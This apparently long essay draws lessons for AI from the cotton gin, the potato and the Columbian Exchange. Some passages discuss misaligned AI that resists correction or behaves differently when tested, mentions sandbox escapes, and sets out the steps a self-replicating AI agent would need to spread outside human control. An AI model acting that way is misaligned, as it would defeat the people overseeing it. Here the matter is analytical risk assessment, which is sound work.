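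The historian Ariel Ron doubts that Whitney's cotton gin was essential to any of this. His Commonplace article *How Eli Whitney Single-handedly Started the Civil War* argues that the main cause was demand from Britain, where inventors had mechanised spinning and mills needed far more raw cotton. Joseph Eve had designed a self-feeding roller gin in 1788, and some farmers used it on short-staple cotton. Whitney's gin tore the fibres, so roller gins stayed in wide use into the 1820s and beyond.

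Ron also points out that the United States was already Britain's largest cotton supplier by 1802, which he considers too early for the new gin to have made much difference. That argument is less convincing, because by then planters had had the gin for nine years, rival makers had rushed to copy it, and cotton output had grown more than twentyfold. But he is surely right that cheap cleaning would have changed little if British mills hadn't wanted the cotton, and that someone else would probably have made cleaning cheaper before long.

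### Whether Whitney meant to reduce slavery

Essays about AI sometimes tell this as a story of good intentions, in which Whitney built a machine to replace enslaved workers and got the opposite of what he wanted. Some history organisations do too. According to the American Battlefield Trust's *Eli Whitney*, he hoped planters would free the people who picked out seeds, and that slavery would end sooner.

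What Whitney wrote in 1793 doesn't support this. He told his father he had heard planters say such a machine would be a great thing for the country and its inventor. A teaching job had turned out to pay half what he expected, and he was now so sure of success that he wouldn't give up his rights for ten thousand dollars. His petition to Jefferson is about output and the quality of the fibre. In another letter to Jefferson, reproduced in History Weblog's *Struggle to patent the cotton gin* (2020), he gave the machine's capacity as the daily task of one enslaved worker, so he evidently expected planters to use enslaved people to run it. He and his partner, Phineas Miller, planned to operate the gins themselves and charge farmers to use them, according to the US National Archives' *Prologue Magazine*.

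Whitney may have had hopes that he never wrote down, but none of these three documents mentions a wish to reduce slavery. By the time Miller defended the patent in court, the partners were claiming credit for the cotton boom, and he argued that cotton could never have succeeded in much of the South without Whitney. As Commonplace describes, the judge largely accepted this argument, and the legend of the gin grew from his decision.

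The correction changes what AI developers could learn from the case. In the legend, a kind man's plan backfires, but the documents show an inventor who wanted to make money and customers who wanted cheaper cleaning, none of whom gave much thought to the people in the fields. This is Merton's immediacy of interest, which fits a commercial technology much better than the legend does.

Whitney told his father that the machine would cut the work fiftyfold "without throwing any class of People out of business", and in a grim sense he was right. The Eli Whitney Museum and Workshop holds that he could not have predicted the consequences. That is true of the Civil War, but he could have worked out by simple arithmetic that cheaper cleaning might mean more work in the fields.

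### How a labour-saving machine can create more labour

Suppose a pound of cotton takes 10 hours of field work and 10 hours of cleaning. The cotton gin cuts the cleaning to 1 hour, so the total falls from 20 hours to 11. If the price is proportional to the labour, it falls to 55 per cent of its original level.

What happens next depends on the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is a constant $\varepsilon$, sales grow by a factor of $(20/11)^{\varepsilon}$, which is about 3.3 when $\varepsilon = 2$. The table shows the hours of work for a market that bought 100 pounds before the gin.

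| | Pounds sold | Field hours | Cleaning hours | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gin | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| With the gin, elasticity 0.5 | 135 | 1,348 | 135 | 1,483 |
| With the gin, elasticity 1 | 182 | 1,818 | 182 | 2,000 |
| With the gin, elasticity 2 | 331 | 3,306 | 331 | 3,636 |

At an elasticity of 2, total labour rises by about 82 per cent and field labour more than triples, even though people grow cotton the same way as before.

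More generally, if an invention multiplies the labour in each unit by some $r$ below 1, it multiplies total labour by $r^{1-\varepsilon}$, so total labour rises exactly when the elasticity $\varepsilon$ is above 1. Economists call a version of this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal. Field labour rises at any elasticity above zero, while cleaning labour falls unless the elasticity is above about 3.9. So a machine can reduce total labour and still increase the demand for the worst part of it.

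The elasticity of 2 and the 10 hours in the field are assumptions, not measurements. If field work took fewer hours, the price would fall further and the effect would be larger. Actual prices also depended on land, transport and profits. British mills were buying more cotton at any given price, so output would have risen somewhat without a new gin. Ron's explanation is compatible with this one, because demand is more likely to be elastic when buyers have machines that can use almost any amount of cotton.

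The arithmetic also gives only hours of work. If the workers had been free, a tripling of demand for field labour would have raised wages. Because Southern law allowed slavery, planters instead bought people, moved them to the cotton fields and forced them to work. A government that wanted to prevent this would have had to act against slavery, since restricting Whitney's gin would have left planters with improved roller gins and the same British customers.

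### Where AI could have the same effect

Three conditions mattered with the cotton gin. The machine made one step cheap and left the rest to people, buyers wanted much more cotton when the price fell, and the people who did the remaining work couldn't refuse it. AI could meet the first two conditions in software. If it makes code cheap to write and customers want far more software, people may spend more hours testing and maintaining it than they ever spent on programming. Tax returns would be different, because a household files only one a year however little it costs. For most of the work that AI can do, nobody knows the elasticity of demand well enough to say which example is typical.

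Automating one step of a process can also raise the value of things other than labour. Secret police once needed a person to listen to every recording, which limited how many were worth making. If AI makes listening almost free, microphones and personal data become more valuable. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention the erosion of privacy as a possible structural harm, and it could happen this way without any malfunction. People under surveillance have little power to refuse, as did the enslaved people who picked cotton, so surveillance is a closer parallel to the cotton gin than software is. The law should therefore limit the collection of recordings, because the cost of analysing them will no longer do so.

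Advanced AI might not meet the first condition. Planters needed so many field workers because nobody had a practical machine for picking cotton until the twentieth century. If AI systems and robots could do every step, cheaper production could greatly increase sales without creating work for anyone. The cotton gin is therefore a better guide to the effects of partial automation than to the effects of AI systems that match skilled people at nearly everything.

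### When the system itself departs from the plan

Whitney's gin cleaned cotton as he intended, and the harm came from what people did once cleaning was cheap. A misaligned AI system is a different problem, because the harm comes from the system's own behaviour. Solving one problem wouldn't solve the other. A perfectly aligned system could still have effects like the gin's by doing exactly what each of a million customers asked.

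People often treat harmful side effects and misalignment as the same thing. Amazon once tried to use an AI system to screen job applications. The system learned from ten years of applications, most of them from men, and it marked women down. Changing Lanes groups this with leaded petrol, as a useful tool with harmful side effects. But leaded petrol did stop engines from knocking, as its makers intended, while Amazon's system failed at its task of picking good candidates, which makes it closer to a small-scale case of misalignment.

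The history of machinery offers rather little guidance on systems that can respond to attempts to correct them. Machines have always broken down, sometimes fatally, but a broken cotton gin doesn't resist being repaired. Nobel could make nitroglycerin safer because it could not respond to his precautions.

Living things are a somewhat better precedent. Insects and bacteria evolve resistance to the poisons and drugs that people use on them, and criminals rewrite malicious software to get past new defences. According to Bocconi University, Mokyr calls this the "red queen effect" and admits that people never quite win such contests. He remains optimistic because people have usually managed to correct the harm their inventions do. His best examples of correction, though, are substances such as asbestos and lead, which didn't change while people worked out what to do about them. A misaligned AI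 system might be more like the bacteria, and perhaps worse, since bacteria can't recognise a test and behave differently during it. The recent sandbox escapes don't settle whether AI systems would resist correction.

Employers and rulers also have centuries of experience with people who were supposed to serve them but pursued their own ends. They learned to divide authority, audit accounts and avoid relying on a single general. These methods work partly because people fear punishment and find it hard to conspire in large numbers, and neither may be true of many copies of the same AI model.

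History is more informative about the people who would decide to use a misaligned system. Uber's engineers understood their car but still put it on the road without its emergency brake, because they had a competitor and a worried boss. AI developers are under the same pressures.

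## The potato: how much one introduced crop changed

Most European farmers refused to grow the potato for about a century after it arrived, and its admirers had to promote it with royal orders and publicity stunts. Economists now credit it with a sizeable share of the Old World's population growth. They have estimated that share and others have checked the estimate, which is rare for claims about the effects of past technologies.

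### How it spread

People in the Andes first grew potatoes between 7,000 and 10,000 years ago, and they learned to manage the risks of growing them. Smithsonian Magazine's *How the Potato Changed the World* reports that in 1995, families in one Peruvian valley still grew an average of 10.6 traditional varieties each. Andean farmers also made chuño by freezing potatoes outdoors overnight, thawing them in the sun and squeezing out the water. Chuño keeps for years, so they had something to eat when a harvest failed. The Spaniards took a few tubers home but did not adopt either practice.

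A hospital in Seville was buying potatoes by 1573, but for most of the seventeenth century Europeans treated the plant as a curiosity. *The Potato's Contribution to Population and Urbanization* (Nunn and Qian, 2011) gives several reasons. The potato belongs to the poisonous nightshade family, its lumpy, discoloured skin reminded people of leprosy, and no European food crop had grown from tubers before. Some English farmers associated it with Roman Catholicism, and "No Potatoes, No Popery!" was an election slogan in 1765.

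Peasants in Ireland and farmers in Flanders and Alsace began to grow potatoes as a field crop in the late seventeenth century. Scandinavians did not start until the middle of the eighteenth. In 1744 Frederick the Great of Prussia ordered his subjects to plant potatoes as insurance against failed grain harvests, and gave them free seed potatoes with instructions. Antoine-Augustin Parmentier, a pharmacist who had stayed healthy on little but potatoes as a prisoner of the Prussians, was the crop's leading promoter in France. He served high society an all-potato dinner, and planted 40 acres on the edge of Paris knowing that hungry people would steal the crop. European sailors took the plant to Asia, and by 1800 farmers in southwest China had replaced their barley, oats and buckwheat with potatoes or maize.

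### Why it fed more people than grain

A wheat plant falls over if its head grows too heavy, but a potato tuber grows underground, so its size isn't limited in this way. Arthur Young surveyed farms across England in the 1760s, and Nunn and Qian use his figures to compare how much food energy an acre of each crop produced. The family in the last column has two adults and three young children.

| Crop | Energy per acre (megajoules) | Acres that feed the family for a year |
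|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 8,900 | 1.7 |
| Oats | 9,300 | 1.6 |
| Barley | 11,400 | 1.4 |
| Potatoes | 31,900 | 0.5 |

Potatoes took more work than grain, about 2.5 times as much labour per acre according to records from one Irish farm. But an acre of potatoes produced about three times the energy, so a day's work still yielded at least as much food. Farmers left a third to a half of their grain land fallow each year, and they could plant potatoes there without losing any grain. Potatoes contain vitamin C, which grain lacks, and with some milk they make a complete if monotonous diet.

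Adam Smith, writing in 1776, and Thomas Malthus, writing in 1798, had no way to measure the potato's effects. Smith praised it as far more productive than wheat, while Malthus worried that it would only increase the number of people and leave them as poor as before.

### How Nunn and Qian measured the effect

Several historians have argued that crowded regions took up the potato because they were short of food. If so, population growth caused the planting, and comparing places that planted many potatoes with places that planted few isn't enough to show the crop's effect. Nunn and Qian therefore looked at where potatoes could grow well, whether or not anyone grew them, since a growing population doesn't change the climate.

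They used data from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which has estimated potential yields worldwide for cells about 56 kilometres across, based mainly on temperature, rainfall, sunshine, soil and slope. They counted land as suitable if it could produce at least 40 per cent of the maximum yield with rain-fed farming and moderate use of inputs. Because the estimates date from the 1990s, they compared them with potato harvests in 1900, the earliest year with figures for many countries, and found a strong correlation.

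They then followed 130 Old World countries, in their modern borders, at twelve dates from 1000 to 1900. Suppose that a suitable and an unsuitable country had grown equally fast before 1700, and that afterwards the suitable one grew faster. The method, a version of what economists call difference-in-differences, credits the potato with the extra growth. In symbols:

$$y_{it} = \beta\,(\ln P_i \times \text{Post}_t) + \sum_j X_i' I_t^{\,j}\,\Phi_j + \gamma_i + \rho_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

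Here $y_{it}$ is the logarithm of country $i$'s population at date $t$ or, in a second set of estimates, the share of its people living in cities of at least 40,000. $P_i$ is the country's area of land suitable for potatoes, and $\text{Post}_t$ is 0 up to 1700 and 1 from 1750. The term $\gamma_i$ absorbs permanent differences between countries, and $\rho_t$ absorbs changes common to all countries at each date. $X_i$ contains other features that might also affect the outcome: the country's elevation, ruggedness, tropical land and land suited to Old World crops. The indicator $I_t^{\,j}$ is 1 at date $j$ and 0 otherwise, which lets the effects of these features ($\Phi_j$) differ between dates. $\varepsilon_{it}$ is what remains unexplained. The main coefficient of interest, $\beta$, is the extra growth that came with suitable land once people had potatoes.

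For population, $\beta$ was 0.032, so 1 per cent more suitable land was associated with about 0.03 per cent more people after 1700. To estimate the total effect, Nunn and Qian subtracted the potato's estimated effect from each country's population in 1900 and summed the results. The logarithm of the Old World's population rose by 0.90 between 1700 and 1900, and without potatoes it would have risen by 0.66. By this estimate, the potato accounts for about 26 per cent of the growth. The same calculation for cities gives 34 per cent. After they controlled for nine more possible causes, including malaria, Atlantic trade, Protestantism and the slave trade, the estimates were 25 per cent for population and 27 per cent for cities.

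The potato's estimated contribution is a quarter of the growth in the logarithm of population, though people usually quote it as "a quarter of population growth". The figures imply that the Old World had about 1.47 billion people in 1900 and would have had about 1.16 billion without potatoes. The difference of 310 million is more than a third of the actual increase.

The timing is consistent with an effect of potatoes. Separate estimates for each date show that the link between land suitable for potatoes and population barely changed between 1200 and 1700, then strengthened at every later date. By 1900 it was more than three times as strong as in 1700. The same method showed no effect when applied to earlier periods, such as 1400 to 1700, as if potatoes had arrived partway through them. The result for cities is less convincing because most of the effect appears only after 1850, when railways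 and factories were also spreading.

Malthus seems to have been at least partly wrong about living standards. Taller adults usually ate better as children, and French soldiers from places fully suited to potatoes gained about half an inch in height, relative to other soldiers, after the crop arrived. The comparison covers 13,646 soldiers born between 1658 and 1770.

### How far to trust the estimate

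Much of the land that suits potatoes is in Europe, and Europe pulled ahead of the rest of the world after 1700 for many other reasons. Someone comparing suitable with unsuitable places could easily credit the potato with the effects of steam engines or overseas trade.

One way round this is to compare countries only with others on the same continent. This lowers the estimate from 0.032 to 0.020, with a standard error of 0.013. Nunn and Qian describe their results within continents as significant, but this country estimate isn't significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The evidence from cities is more reassuring. When they left out Europe and compared cities within each of the other continents, they got an estimate of 0.039, which is only just significant at that level.

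The estimates also changed considerably between drafts. Nunn and Qian's June 2009 conference paper, *The Potato's Contribution to World Population and Urbanization*, gave 18 per cent as its most conservative estimate. A month later, *The Potato's Contribution to Population and Urbanization* (Nunn and Qian, 2009), the working-paper version of the published article, gave quite different figures for population and for cities.

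| Version | Share of population growth | Share of urbanisation | Growth measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nunn and Qian, July 2009 | 12% | 47% | From the average for 1000–1700 to the average for 1700–1900 |
| Nunn and Qian, 2011, main estimate | 26% | 34% | From 1700 to 1900 |
| Nunn and Qian, 2011, all controls | 25% | 27% | From 1700 to 1900 |

Part of the change in the estimates comes only from calculating the percentage from a different total. They also switched from the proportion of a country's land that suits potatoes to the total area of suitable land, added dates, and raised the population at which a town counts as a city from 20,000 to 40,000. Each choice is defensible, but such choices can double one estimate and cut another by more than a quarter, so nobody should quote either to the nearest per cent.

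In *Potatoes*, a review commissioned by the Forethought Foundation, Villalobos and Sevilla reran the main regressions and got the same results. They concluded that the potato caused between a sixth and a quarter of the population growth. The lower figure comes from the comparison within continents.

They then checked several ways the correlation could be spurious. Researchers who try many outcomes are likely to find an effect in one by luck, but Nunn and Qian examined two main outcomes, and the result would hold unless they had tried about ten or more. The size of the effect is also plausible. If a fifth of the land suits potatoes, potatoes triple the food from that land, and population grows to match, the logarithm of population should rise by $\ln(\tfrac{4}{5} + 3 \times \tfrac{1}{5}) \approx 0.34$. The estimated rise is about 0.24. A study of this size has only a 57 per cent chance of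 detecting an effect as large as they expected. They call this adequate, though researchers usually aim for 80 per cent.

The hardest problem is that neighbouring countries resemble each other, so 130 countries contain less information than 130 independent cases would. Villalobos and Sevilla found that this resemblance was strong. Instead of recalculating the margin of error to account for it, they relied on a 2020 paper by the economist Morgan Kelly, which had found that the correction would only strengthen the result. Kelly then told them that he no longer trusted the method in his paper. Nunn and Qian had corrected for the same problem in a different way and found that it changed almost nothing, which is somewhat reassuring.

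The potato very probably increased the Old World's population by a lot, but exactly how much is far less certain. Even if the main estimate is unbiased, its margin of error means the potato could account for anywhere from roughly 7 to 45 per cent of the population growth.

### The Irish famine

All of Europe's potatoes descended from a few imported tubers. Farmers grow potatoes by planting pieces of old ones, so each new plant is a clone, and a disease that could kill one plant could kill nearly all of them.

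Such a disease, caused by the water mould *Phytophthora infestans*, broke out in Flanders in the early summer of 1845. It probably came from the Americas, perhaps on ships carrying fertiliser from Peru, though nobody can prove it. By September it was in Ireland, where farmers had planted about 2.1 million acres of potatoes. Within two months they had lost between a quarter and a third of the crop. The next two years were worse, and the blight didn't subside until 1852. A million or more people died, and another two million left Ireland within a decade.

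The same blight destroyed potatoes in the Netherlands, Germany, Denmark and England, but far fewer people died there than in Ireland. One difference is that about 40 per cent of the Irish had no solid food except potatoes, compared with 10 to 30 per cent of people in the Netherlands, Belgium and Prussia, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Irish labourers were also too poor to buy grain when the potatoes rotted.

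Government policy also contributed to the deaths. Ireland was part of the United Kingdom, the leading industrial power of the day. The government first bought American maize and later relied on public works, which paid starving people too little and too late. In the summer of 1847 its soup kitchens fed about three million people a day. It then closed them and left relief to be funded by local taxes in a ruined country. Historians still argue about how many deaths the government could have prevented, but it had shown that it could feed millions, so it is hard to blame all the deaths on the mould.

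Elsewhere the potato made famine less likely. Frederick had wanted it as insurance in case the grain failed, and routine famine almost disappeared from the potato-growing region between Ireland and the Urals. Having two staples protects people when one fails, but in much of Ireland the potato had become the only staple.

### Fewer wars, more pesticides and European empire

People have credited the potato with many other effects, on evidence of very mixed quality. Murat Iyigun, Nunn and Qian later examined battles in Europe, the Near East and North Africa between 1400 and 1900, and concluded that potatoes reduced conflict for about two centuries, mainly within states. Their statistical study is careful, and the effect is plausible, since hungry people have more to fight over. But the study relies on the same comparison between suitable and unsuitable land, so it doesn't independently support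 that method.

The link with pesticides is well documented. In the early 1860s the Colorado beetle, which had lived on a wild relative of the potato, reached farms near the Missouri River that were densely planted with a few varieties of potato, and then spread to the Atlantic. Desperate farmers found that an arsenic-based green paint killed it, and chemists developed similar poisons for other pests. By 1912 the beetle was showing signs of resistance, but farmers hardly noticed because the industry kept selling them new compounds. A pesticide industry might have developed without the potato, since farmers had plenty of other insects to kill.

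Guano, the dried droppings of seabirds, is a weaker example of the potato's effects. Peru exported about 13 million tons of it in 40 years, much of it dug by Chinese labourers in terrible conditions. The trade got European and American farmers used to buying fertiliser from far away. Smithsonian Magazine treats the potato and guano as parts of one agricultural revolution. Both came from the same part of the world, but farmers short of nitrogen would have wanted guano for their wheat even without the potato.

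The historian William McNeill made the largest claim. He argued that potatoes, by feeding growing populations, allowed a handful of European nations to dominate most of the world between 1750 and 1950. He called them an essential factor, though not the only one. Nunn and Qian's results support the claim about population. Nobody has tested the claim about dominance in a comparable way, and dominance required much more than food, including ships, guns, credit and governments that wanted colonies. Ireland depended on potatoes more than anywhere else, yet it was under British rule for most of the period.

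### What a ruler could have known in 1650

In 1650, a well-read European ruler with potatoes in the palace garden could have planted a trial field to learn how much more food they gave than wheat. Travellers could have described how Andean farmers grew many varieties and stored chuño, or freeze-dried potatoes. The danger of relying on one staple was already familiar, since France had about 40 nationwide famines between 1500 and 1800, by Fernand Braudel's count.

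No one could have predicted the blight, because it hadn't reached Europe and nobody knew that microbes cause disease. The ruler could hardly have predicted hundreds of millions of extra people either. But the ruler could have known that a crop can fail, and could have prepared for a failure without knowing its cause.

A rule that would have kept the gains and avoided the famine is much harder to find. A ban would have lost the food potatoes provided. Requiring farmers to grow several varieties might not have worked, because variety helps only if some of the plants survive, and breeders made no concerted effort to develop resistance until after the blight struck. Requiring people to keep growing grain would have suited Prussian farmers with fallow land to spare. But an Irish labourer who could feed a family on half an acre of potatoes would have needed three times the land to do it with oats,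 so the rule would have meant immediate hunger for him unless somebody also gave him land or better wages.

The best safeguard would probably have been a promise to feed people when the harvest failed, backed by stores of grain and money for imports. It would have let everyone plant what they liked and worked whatever caused the failure. Its weakness is political, because the stores look wasteful in every good year. The government that has to keep the promise also may not care much about the people it was made to, and in 1847 the British government closed the soup kitchens in Ireland even though it knew what was happening.

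### Which lessons carry over to AI

People who write about AI rarely mention the potato, and nobody seems to have compared the two at length. The comparison has therefore received little criticism, and each lesson drawn from it has to go through the transfer test.

One possible lesson is that large effects can come from ordinary uses. The potato changed the world as a cheap everyday food, while a government looking for important technologies in 1700 would probably have looked at ships and guns. The potato is good evidence that this can happen but almost no evidence of how often, because people remember it for its effects and have forgotten most of the other plants that sailors brought home. With AI, the mechanism would be the same, with millions of people separately adopting something useful. The comparison doesn't predict any particular effect, but it is a reason to collect data on routine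 uses, such as schoolwork and office correspondence, as well as to test for dangerous abilities.

The lesson that uniformity creates shared failure is much stronger, because biologists understand the mechanism and anyone can write it down. Suppose a country divides its land equally among $n$ varieties, each of which fails completely in a given year with probability $p$. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the failures of any two, the variance of the share of the crop that the country loses is

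$$p(1-p)\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right]$$

If $p$ is one in twenty, a country that grows only clones ($\rho = 1$) loses its whole crop about once in twenty years, while a country with five varieties that fail independently ($\rho = 0$) loses its whole crop about once in 3.2 million years. The average loss is 5 per cent a year in both cases, so a long run of ordinary harvests is little evidence of how likely a total loss is.

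AI meets this condition more fully than the potato did. Potato clones grow in different soils, but copies of a model are identical, so an input that defeats the safeguards of one will usually defeat those of the others. If banks, hospitals and power companies all rely on one model, their systems can all fail in the same week. Using models from several developers would help, but perhaps less than it seems to, because developers train on much of the same text with similar methods. If the models' failures had a correlation of 0.5, using five models equally instead of one would cut the variance in total failures by only 40 per cent, and adding more models could never cut it by more than half.

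AI differs greatly from the potato in how quickly faults can be corrected. Irish farmers couldn't replace a crop in the ground, and had no resistant variety to plant instead. A developer that understands a fault can often correct every copy on its own servers within hours. But faulty updates can also spread quickly. In July 2024, one from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers before most of their owners knew it existed. Developers also have to find a fault before they can fix it. If a model were misaligned, every copy would have the same flaw from the start, and developers might not recognise it.

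Regulators should therefore find out how many essential services depend on the same model. They could do this without settling how capable AI will become. They should also be wary of measuring safety by the number of suppliers, and look for evidence that the suppliers' models fail on different inputs.

The last candidate, that benefits can hide growing dependence, needs rewording, because anyone could see how much people in Ireland relied on potatoes. The dependence became harder to reverse as potatoes fed more people on smaller plots, because the land could no longer support the same people on grain. Economists call this lock-in, meaning that changing course has become very difficult or impossible. In Ireland it developed over a long series of good harvests.

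AI could produce lock-in through skills instead of land. A hospital that uses AI to read scans may stop training people to read them, and after ten years it couldn't go back. Whether this happens depends on what employers do, so nobody can predict it from the technology alone. A regulator can test for it by having a hospital work without its AI system for a few days and seeing what goes wrong. Keeping people in practice costs money, and the organisations with the least to spare will be the first to stop, much as the poorest Irish families had no grain. If the public wants these organisations to have a fallback, it will probably have to pay for it.

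## The Columbian Exchange: spread that cannot be reversed

Much of what crossed the Atlantic after 1492 spread without deliberate help, unlike potatoes, which farmers in Europe had to plant. In a 1972 book, the historian Alfred Crosby named this traffic between the continents the Columbian Exchange. Smallpox and measles travelled west and reached places no European had yet seen, and within about a century the population of the Americas had collapsed.

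The exchange counts as the effect of a technology because it depended on ships that could cross an ocean and come back. The people on board meant to trade, settle and conquer, not to start epidemics, and nobody then knew what caused an epidemic. Once ships had made contact, living things did much of the spreading on their own.

People draw two arguments about AI from this history. One is that nobody can recall things that copy themselves once they are released. The other is about Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro, who overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires although each had landed with only a few hundred Spaniards. The arguments depend on different facts, so someone can accept one and reject the other.

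### How many people died

*Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) combines 119 published regional estimates to put the population of the Americas in 1492 at about 60.5 million. It estimates that the population had fallen by 90 per cent, to about 6 million, by 1600, which implies 54.5 million deaths. The team's own summary, *European colonisation of the Americas might have caused global cooling* (World Economic Forum, 2019), gives 56 million deaths, around a tenth of everyone then alive.

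When regional estimates of the population of the Americas in 1492 are combined, half of the totals fall between 44.8 and 78.2 million, but historians disagree much more than this range suggests. Published estimates range from 2.2 to 52 million for central Mexico alone, and from 0.9 to 18 million for the United States and Canada. Historians using the same friar's report have put the population of Hispaniola, the island where Columbus landed, at anything from 60,000 to 8 million.

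The range is narrow partly because of how Koch and colleagues calculated it. They gave every estimate equal weight and added the regional figures together in every possible combination, so a high figure for Mexico was as likely to be paired with a low figure for Peru as with a high one. But a scholar whose estimate is high or low for one region often estimates the same way for others. Ángel Rosenblat's figures are among the lowest for Mexico, Central America and Amazonia, and Henry Dobyns's are the highest for central Mexico, Central America and North America. Adding one scholar's low figures to the other's high ones cancels out much of their disagreement.

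Book and Sword's *The Population of the Americas in 1492 is Disputed* (2025), by an ancient historian, argues that guesses at the total have a minimum but no maximum, so any average of them will be too high. It considers the total uncertain by a factor of 20. Collen, Johar and colleagues (2022), in *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas*, are more confident. They report published totals of 10 to 120 million, favour the higher range of 75 to 100 million, and estimate that 75 to 95 per cent of the population was lost. Than (2011), in *Massive Population Drop Found for Native Americans, DNA Shows*, describes a genetic study that found the population fell by only about half. However, DNA from living people is a poor guide to communities that left no descendants, and Book and Sword finds the result hard to reconcile with other evidence.

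The percentage lost depends less on the estimate of the 1492 population than the death toll does. If 6 million people were alive in 1600, the loss was 40 per cent from a starting population of 10 million, 70 per cent from 20 million, 90 per cent from 60 million and 94 per cent from 100 million. Any estimate of at least 45 million for 1492 therefore implies a loss of at least about 87 per cent, if the figure for 1600 is about right.

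The collapse may have cooled the planet slightly. Forest grew back over about 56 million hectares of abandoned land, and Koch and colleagues estimate that this took about 3.5 parts per million of carbon dioxide out of the air. Ice cores show a total fall of 7 to 10 parts per million around 1600. The link is plausible but not settled, because half of the 24 charcoal records they examined show no clear change in burning. If they are right, the collapse had an effect that no one in 1492 could have foreseen.

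### Disease, violence and enslavement

In 1976 Crosby popularised the idea of "virgin soil" epidemics, which strike people who have never been exposed to a disease and so have almost no defence against it. Many later writers reduced this to the claim that Native Americans had "no immunity". The historian David Jones objects that the phrase covers three different claims. People might have lacked protective genes, an explanation Crosby himself played down; they might have lacked the antibodies that survivors of a childhood infection carry; or hunger and exhaustion under colonial rule might have weakened them.

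There is some reason to agree with Crosby about that. Smallpox also killed many Europeans, including 20 to 25 per cent of Icelanders in 1707–1709, according to figures collected by Koch and colleagues. The first smallpox epidemic in Mexico, in 1520, killed an estimated 30 to 50 per cent. The Americas also suffered one new disease after another. If eight diseases each kill 30 per cent of the people still alive, and births never make up the losses, the total loss is $1 - 0.7^8$, or about 94 per cent.

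Births usually do make up such losses, however, as they eventually did in Europe after the Black Death. So part of the question is why numbers in the Americas kept falling, and here war, forced labour, hunger and expulsion from the land have to be part of the answer. On Hispaniola, a census counted 60,000 indigenous people in 1508. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* dates the island's first smallpox outbreak to 1507, so if the population had been in the millions in 1492, smallpox can't explain most of the fall. (There may have been an earlier outbreak of something else in 1497.)

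*Beyond Germs*, a collection of essays on North America, makes the strongest case against disease as the main explanation. Its central argument, according to The BC Review's *Devastation beyond germs*, is that disease played a role but not necessarily the dominant one. UBC Press' page for the book goes further, saying that a generation of scholars overemphasised disease and played down what Europeans did. Evidence from Amazonia points the other way. *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015) compiled data on 117 epidemics in 59 societies between 1875 and 2008, and found that death rates fell with time since peaceful contact. This is what we would expect if first exposure is especially dangerous, although people were also more likely to record the worst outbreaks.

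Collen and colleagues describe the dispute as still intense, and it may have no numerical answer. If a man dies of measles that he would have survived with enough to eat, measles and hunger both caused his death, and there is no correct way to split the blame into percentages. Without disease, the population probably would not have fallen by as much as 90 per cent, and colonial rule probably made the epidemics far deadlier and recovery much slower.

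Jones suspects that the "no immunity" explanation is popular partly because it makes the deaths nobody's fault. The Spanish could have stopped working sick people to death, even though nobody in the sixteenth century could have stopped smallpox once it was ashore. When something can't be recalled, the harm it does still depends on how people treat those it reaches.

### Why the time to act is early

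A self-propagating introduction multiplies and spreads after its release without further human decisions. Smallpox and Australia's rabbits are both examples. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported about 24 rabbits from England for hunting and released them on his estate in Victoria. Geneticists have traced most of the country's wild rabbits to that shipment. Settlers had brought in rabbits many times since 1788 without starting an invasion.

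Suppose the rabbits triple every year and hunters can kill a fixed number $K$ annually. If $R$ is the yearly growth factor, the population follows

$$N_{t+1} = R N_t - K$$

and it shrinks only while $N_t$ is below $K/(R-1)$. With $R = 3$, that is half the number the hunters can kill in a year. The table shows how long they have before 24 rabbits grow past that limit, if nobody hunts in the meantime.

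| Rabbits the hunters can kill each year | Largest population they can reduce | Years until it is too late |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4.9 |
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 7.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 9.1 |

Making the hunt ten times larger gives people only about two more years to stop the rabbits, while one person with a gun could have ended the problem in the first week. The tripling is an assumption, but it gives about 1.4 million rabbits after ten years. That roughly fits the often repeated claim that by then people could kill two million a year without any visible effect.

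The early stage is also when nobody knows there is a problem. Austin wanted the rabbits, and the earlier releases had given his neighbours no reason to worry. Ecologists have a rough rule that about one in ten introduced species establishes itself, and about one in ten of those becomes a pest. The rule has many exceptions, but if it is roughly right, stopping every introduction early will mostly stop harmless species. That can still be worthwhile if the rare disaster is bad enough, and inspection at the port costs far less than trying to remove rabbits from a continent.

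Late action can work if the remedy kills a proportion of the population instead of a fixed number. A population of any size will then shrink if the remedy kills more than $1 - 1/R$ of the animals each year, which is two-thirds when $R = 3$. In 1950 Australian scientists released the myxoma virus, which spread from rabbit to rabbit and killed the great majority of them. Like the rabbits, the virus had been introduced and spread on its own. Within a few years the rabbits were becoming resistant and the virus milder, and Australia still has rabbits.

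### Whether software could spread in this way

Simple programs have been copying themselves from one computer to another for decades. In 1988 a graduate student released one, called a worm, that disabled thousands of machines because it spread much faster than he had expected. But a worm of that kind has a fixed method, so it can no longer spread once people repair the weakness it uses. A patch works like the myxoma virus, since it can reach most machines at once however many copies of the worm there are.

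An AI agent, a system that carries out computer tasks by itself, would be harder to stop if it could find a new method whenever people blocked the old one. To spread without human decisions, it would have to obtain a copy of the model it runs on, find computers powerful enough to run it, pay for them or take them over, and keep the copies running while people tried to delete them.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has tested component skills of this kind separately. The best models failed nearly all of its tests in 2023 but passed more than half in 2025, and they were better at the early steps than at keeping copies running for long. The institute cautioned that the tests were simplified and controlled, and that models were unlikely to manage the whole sequence under real-world conditions. Completing a sequence is also harder than completing any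 one step, since a system that succeeds at each of five independent steps 60 per cent of the time completes all five about 8 per cent of the time. Models have improved since the 2025 tests, however.

The biggest difference between AI models and rabbits is where they can survive. Rabbits could find grass almost anywhere in Australia, but the most capable models need expensive chips, mostly in data centres whose owners charge for their use and notice unpaid bills. Large models are therefore unlikely to spread and sustain themselves outside human control for now. Smaller models are much less constrained because they run on ordinary computers, and they improve every year.

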